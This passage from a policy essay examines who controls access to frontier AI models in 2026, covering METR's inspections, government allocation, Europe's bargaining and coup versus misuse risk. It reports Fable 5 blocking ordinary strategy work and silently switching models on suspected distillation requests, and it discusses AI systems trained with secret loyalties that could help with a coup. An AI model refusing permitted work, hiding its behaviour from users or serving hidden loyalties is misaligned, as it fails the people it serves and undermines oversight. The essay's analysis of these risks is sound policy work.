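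Outside inspection would then matter even more than it does for a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one such inspection, in which participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for a release. In September, Amodei proposed going further by giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

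Inspectors have disagreed with the company that gave them access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR later judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

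METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk in November. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

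A government laboratory would have the same reason to hide its methods, and could classify them. A legislature could give cleared inspectors access, though the public would still have to trust their findings. Lawmakers can improve inspection without changing who owns the models. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that includes reporting on the risks of internal use. A similar duty could apply to both companies and public laboratories, with inspectors whom neither could dismiss.

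## Who gains power when access is restricted

Restricting a frontier model gives the people who still have it an advantage over everyone else. They learn about software flaws earlier, do research faster and can build better products. People waiting for access also have a reason to please whoever grants it.

Early knowledge of a flaw is as useful for attack as for repair. The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points out that intelligence agencies such as the NSA keep some flaws secret to exploit them. Such an agency would like to know which of these flaws a new model can find, so that it could use them before the owners install a fix. Leicht is speculating, but the NSA's role in testing new models under the June executive order may give it the opportunity.

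A fixed delay in access also puts outside researchers further behind as progress speeds up. The essay *Model access for third-parties* estimates this effect using forecasts based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In June 2028, the newest AI would make software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a version three months older would make it about twice as fast. Researchers with the newest AI would therefore work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who had to wait three months for it. By May 2029, the speedups would be 1,700 and 84 times, and researchers with the newest AI would work about 20 times as fast as those outsiders. These are guesses about unusually fast progress, and the essay's author thinks they overstate the gap for work other than software.

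### Companies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete for access to models. Selective access lets developers charge for their strongest models while keeping the most dangerous abilities from criminals.

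Some applicants compete with the company that decides on their application. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own repair tool, Claude Security, and a start-up with a similar product would need Anthropic's permission to use the same model. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to tell whether it had. Project Glasswing's launch partners also included Google and Microsoft, which sell their own security products.

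Control over a hosted model also lets a developer weaken competitors' work without cutting off their access. Fable 5 passed requests it detected as risky, about hacking or biology, to an older model and told the user. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 also switched models for requests that looked like distillation, but without telling the user. Because the policy was known, AI researchers could object to it, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the launch.

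### Governments

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to a repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The official may have meant that there is no formal approval procedure, but the Commerce Department's June list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 shows that the government had chosen customers at least once.

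A government can use the same power against other countries. In June, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that even the closest US allies would be denied access. The administration later eased its restrictions. Leicht expects some future administration to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, as the current one has done with intelligence sharing in trade talks. He gives no example involving an AI model.

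Such threats are weaker when the other country has an alternative. The Stimson Center warns that countries worried about losing access may adopt Chinese systems instead. If Washington cuts off a government that can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, that government falls only those few months behind. But it falls behind again with each new generation, and it still has to defend itself against anyone who has the newest model.

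### Europe and countries with less influence

The European Union's attempt to get Mythos shows how much a large, rich ally can obtain by bargaining. Almost all the organisations that had the model in April were American. Members of the European Parliament were furious, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In the same article, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defended Anthropic's choice. He suggested that the company might want only the best outside testers, to reduce leaks and bureaucracy, and that the EU's AI Office lacked the proven record of Britain's AISI.

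Competition between developers helped the Europeans. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier* reports that while Anthropic was under pressure, OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British finance minister now at the company, to offer the European Commission its own new model. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos. Someone who uses a hosted model to search for weaknesses may reveal them to the model's owner, so access can create a new dependence on that owner.

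The American export order interrupted the talks, and ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In June, Anthropic had forecast that others would catch up in 6 to 12 months. If that was right, ENISA received Mythos 5 with three to nine months of the lead left. ENISA had obtained OpenAI's most advanced models earlier, including GPT-6 Astra, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant*.

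Britain's AISI, by contrast, had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release. A British government source told the *Financial Times* that security officials feared this was a sign of things to come, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). The public explanation doesn't make clear whether Anthropic or the American government was responsible. Law had preferred AISI in May because of its proven testing record, but that record evidently didn't guarantee it access in September.

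Poorer countries have less to offer, and Leicht thinks the shortage of computing power will make this matter more. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips. A developer therefore gives up little by neglecting a small market. Leicht notes that the newest models have also become more expensive to run. He can imagine the United States giving its own companies first claim on American models.

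Leicht proposes that an allied country give an American company cheap energy for a data centre in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access, and cut off the power if the company breaks its promise. This could work against a company that prefers other customers, but it would be less effective against the US government, which could make keeping the promise illegal. He hopes American companies with money invested abroad would lobby against such an order, but the prospect of lost business for Anthropic didn't prevent the June order.

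Building an independent alternative has also become harder for some countries. According to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), on 19 November the United States began requiring licences to send advanced computing equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks the equipment might be diverted elsewhere. Exports can still go ahead with a licence, but American officials now have a say in how quickly a country such as Brazil can build a data centre.

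### Universities, small companies and individuals

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who can do the most advanced research. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI and now struggle to get access to the systems built on them. He thinks restricting access this way makes AI less safe as well as less fair, because aviation and medicine improved when outsiders were free to find mistakes. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would share large amounts of computing power and access to the strongest models.

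Andy Konwinski has a stake in the outcome. He co-founded Databricks, which sells tools to companies that build their own AI systems, and Perplexity, an AI search company that has relied on other developers' models. Both companies could gain from wider access. He is also helping to create the commons he recommends. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies, so it would still need them to share their best models, and they could refuse.

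He compares AI with the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that let entrepreneurs build services without asking permission. The comparison fits the social benefits well but the costs less well, because a copy of a frontier model, unlike a copy of a protocol, is useful only to someone with the chips to run it.

In 2026, small research groups had some of the problems Konwinski describes, though the evidence is anecdotal. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, said Fable 5 fairly often blocked ordinary strategy work such as reviewing documents. Security organisations could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for looser safeguards, but another commenter knew of no similar scheme for AI research.

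Participants also discussed whether groups that depend on a developer's goodwill should keep quiet about their access. One thought evaluators had good reason not to disclose special access, because other groups would then pester developers for the same. Another thought it would be very bad if evaluators couldn't complain publicly about being denied access. Some groups have spoken openly, including METR, which has said that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards so that it could test the model before release. Still, any outside inspector who needs a company's permission could lose access by criticising it.

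### A small group or a single user

The most extreme danger of exclusive access is a coup, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, a leader might no longer need other people to cooperate.

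"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three sources of risk. AI systems could be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law, or have secret loyalties that someone trained into them. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is better than humans at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. No model released in 2026 is known to be that capable, and about 200 organisations had access to Mythos by June. Unreleased models inside companies are closer to exclusive access, especially if a company limits its best model to a few employees.

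Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent parties to share the most powerful capabilities, but they don't conclude that everyone should have them. They also want rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, and audits for hidden loyalties. Howard starts from a similar fear but prefers open weights.

The opposite worry is that wide access would let one person cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from materials found in most homes. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, one of them would do it. Bostrom considers extensive surveillance as a possible defence but recognises that a despot could use it to hold on to power.

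A simple calculation shows how the two worries lead to different numbers of users. Suppose one holder of a powerful model attempts a coup, and each other holder has an independent one-in-two chance of stopping it. Suppose also that every holder has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of using the model to cause another kind of catastrophe. With n holders, the chance that nobody stops the coup is 0.5^(n−1), and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^n.

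| Holders | Chance that nobody stops the coup | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 63% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first few extra holders provide most of the protection against a coup, while the danger from a malicious user keeps growing as access widens. The risk of a coup is therefore a good reason to have more than one owner, but not to sell such a model to everybody. Wide access also increases the risk of misuse, which is a good reason to have few users, though those few may not be trustworthy.

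The protection from having several holders depends on their independence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with one another, but all three have to obey orders from the US Commerce Department. Against a coup led by an American president, they might offer little more protection than a single company would. Legislators, courts or allied governments would be a better check if they had comparable systems, so AISI's loss of early access weakens a potential check as well as being a diplomatic slight.

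Ten holders would also leave nearly everyone else as dependent as before. Preventing a coup is a much narrower aim than the equal access Konwinski wants for researchers or the economic opportunities Leicht wants for middle powers.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Americans appear to share the fear of malicious users but not to trust companies to deal with it alone. In a September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, more respondents worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing the risk.

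In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in the same month, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards.

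None of these questions is about who should be able to use the strongest models. Someone can want federal safety standards and still object to an official approving customers one by one. A useful poll would offer a choice between sale to anyone, access for vetted users and access only for public laboratories, and describe the drawbacks of each. Many people might answer differently if they knew a restriction applied to a chatbot they use.

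### Making decisions less arbitrary

Published criteria would let applicants see why they were refused access and let outsiders check for favouritism. Anthropic has explained what it looked for when it expanded Project Glasswing, but the government's framework for new models was still secret in October. The November rule on chips shows that secrecy is avoidable, since it names the countries it covers and gives a threshold for computing power. Even with published criteria, someone would still have to make political choices, such as whether an elected government that jails its opponents qualifies under a rule favouring democratic governments.

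A right of appeal would help correct mistakes. American exporters can appeal against many export licensing decisions, but the appeal goes to a senior official of the Commerce Department, which made the original decision. The law also exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review. This process does little for a would-be foreign customer, such as a hospital. The EU's Digital Services Act offers more to users of online platforms, who can challenge a suspended account through the company's complaints system and then take the dispute to a certified outside body, though that body can't impose a binding settlement. Lawmakers could extend a similar right to people refused access to a restricted AI model, with special arrangements for secret evidence.

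No body independent of both developers and the executive seems to allocate access to frontier models anywhere. The same EU law contains a partial precedent. Researchers who want internal data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, purpose and data security. If the regulator approves them, the platform has to provide the data unless it successfully asks for a change to the request. A similar body for AI would stop a developer from denying access to its critics or competitors. It would need members whom a president could not easily dismiss, as well as the developer's knowledge of what the model can do.

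Access reserved for researchers exists mainly for testing. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to get versions with minimal safeguards. But the code is voluntary, and permission to test a model is different from permission to use it for one's own research. *Model access for third-parties* argues that developers should offer outside safety groups their best internal models at cost, and predicts that philanthropists will pay. A government could require developers to set aside a share of computing time for such groups and let an independent body distribute it.

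An end date would make officials justify a restriction again instead of leaving it in place out of habit. Congress has often set end dates for surveillance powers, which lapse unless it renews them. None of the main restrictions of 2026 began with a published end date. Automatic release would be reckless for a model that could help one user start an epidemic, so the date should trigger a new decision with published reasons. If a model is restricted because of its hacking ability, the review could come early, as soon as someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.
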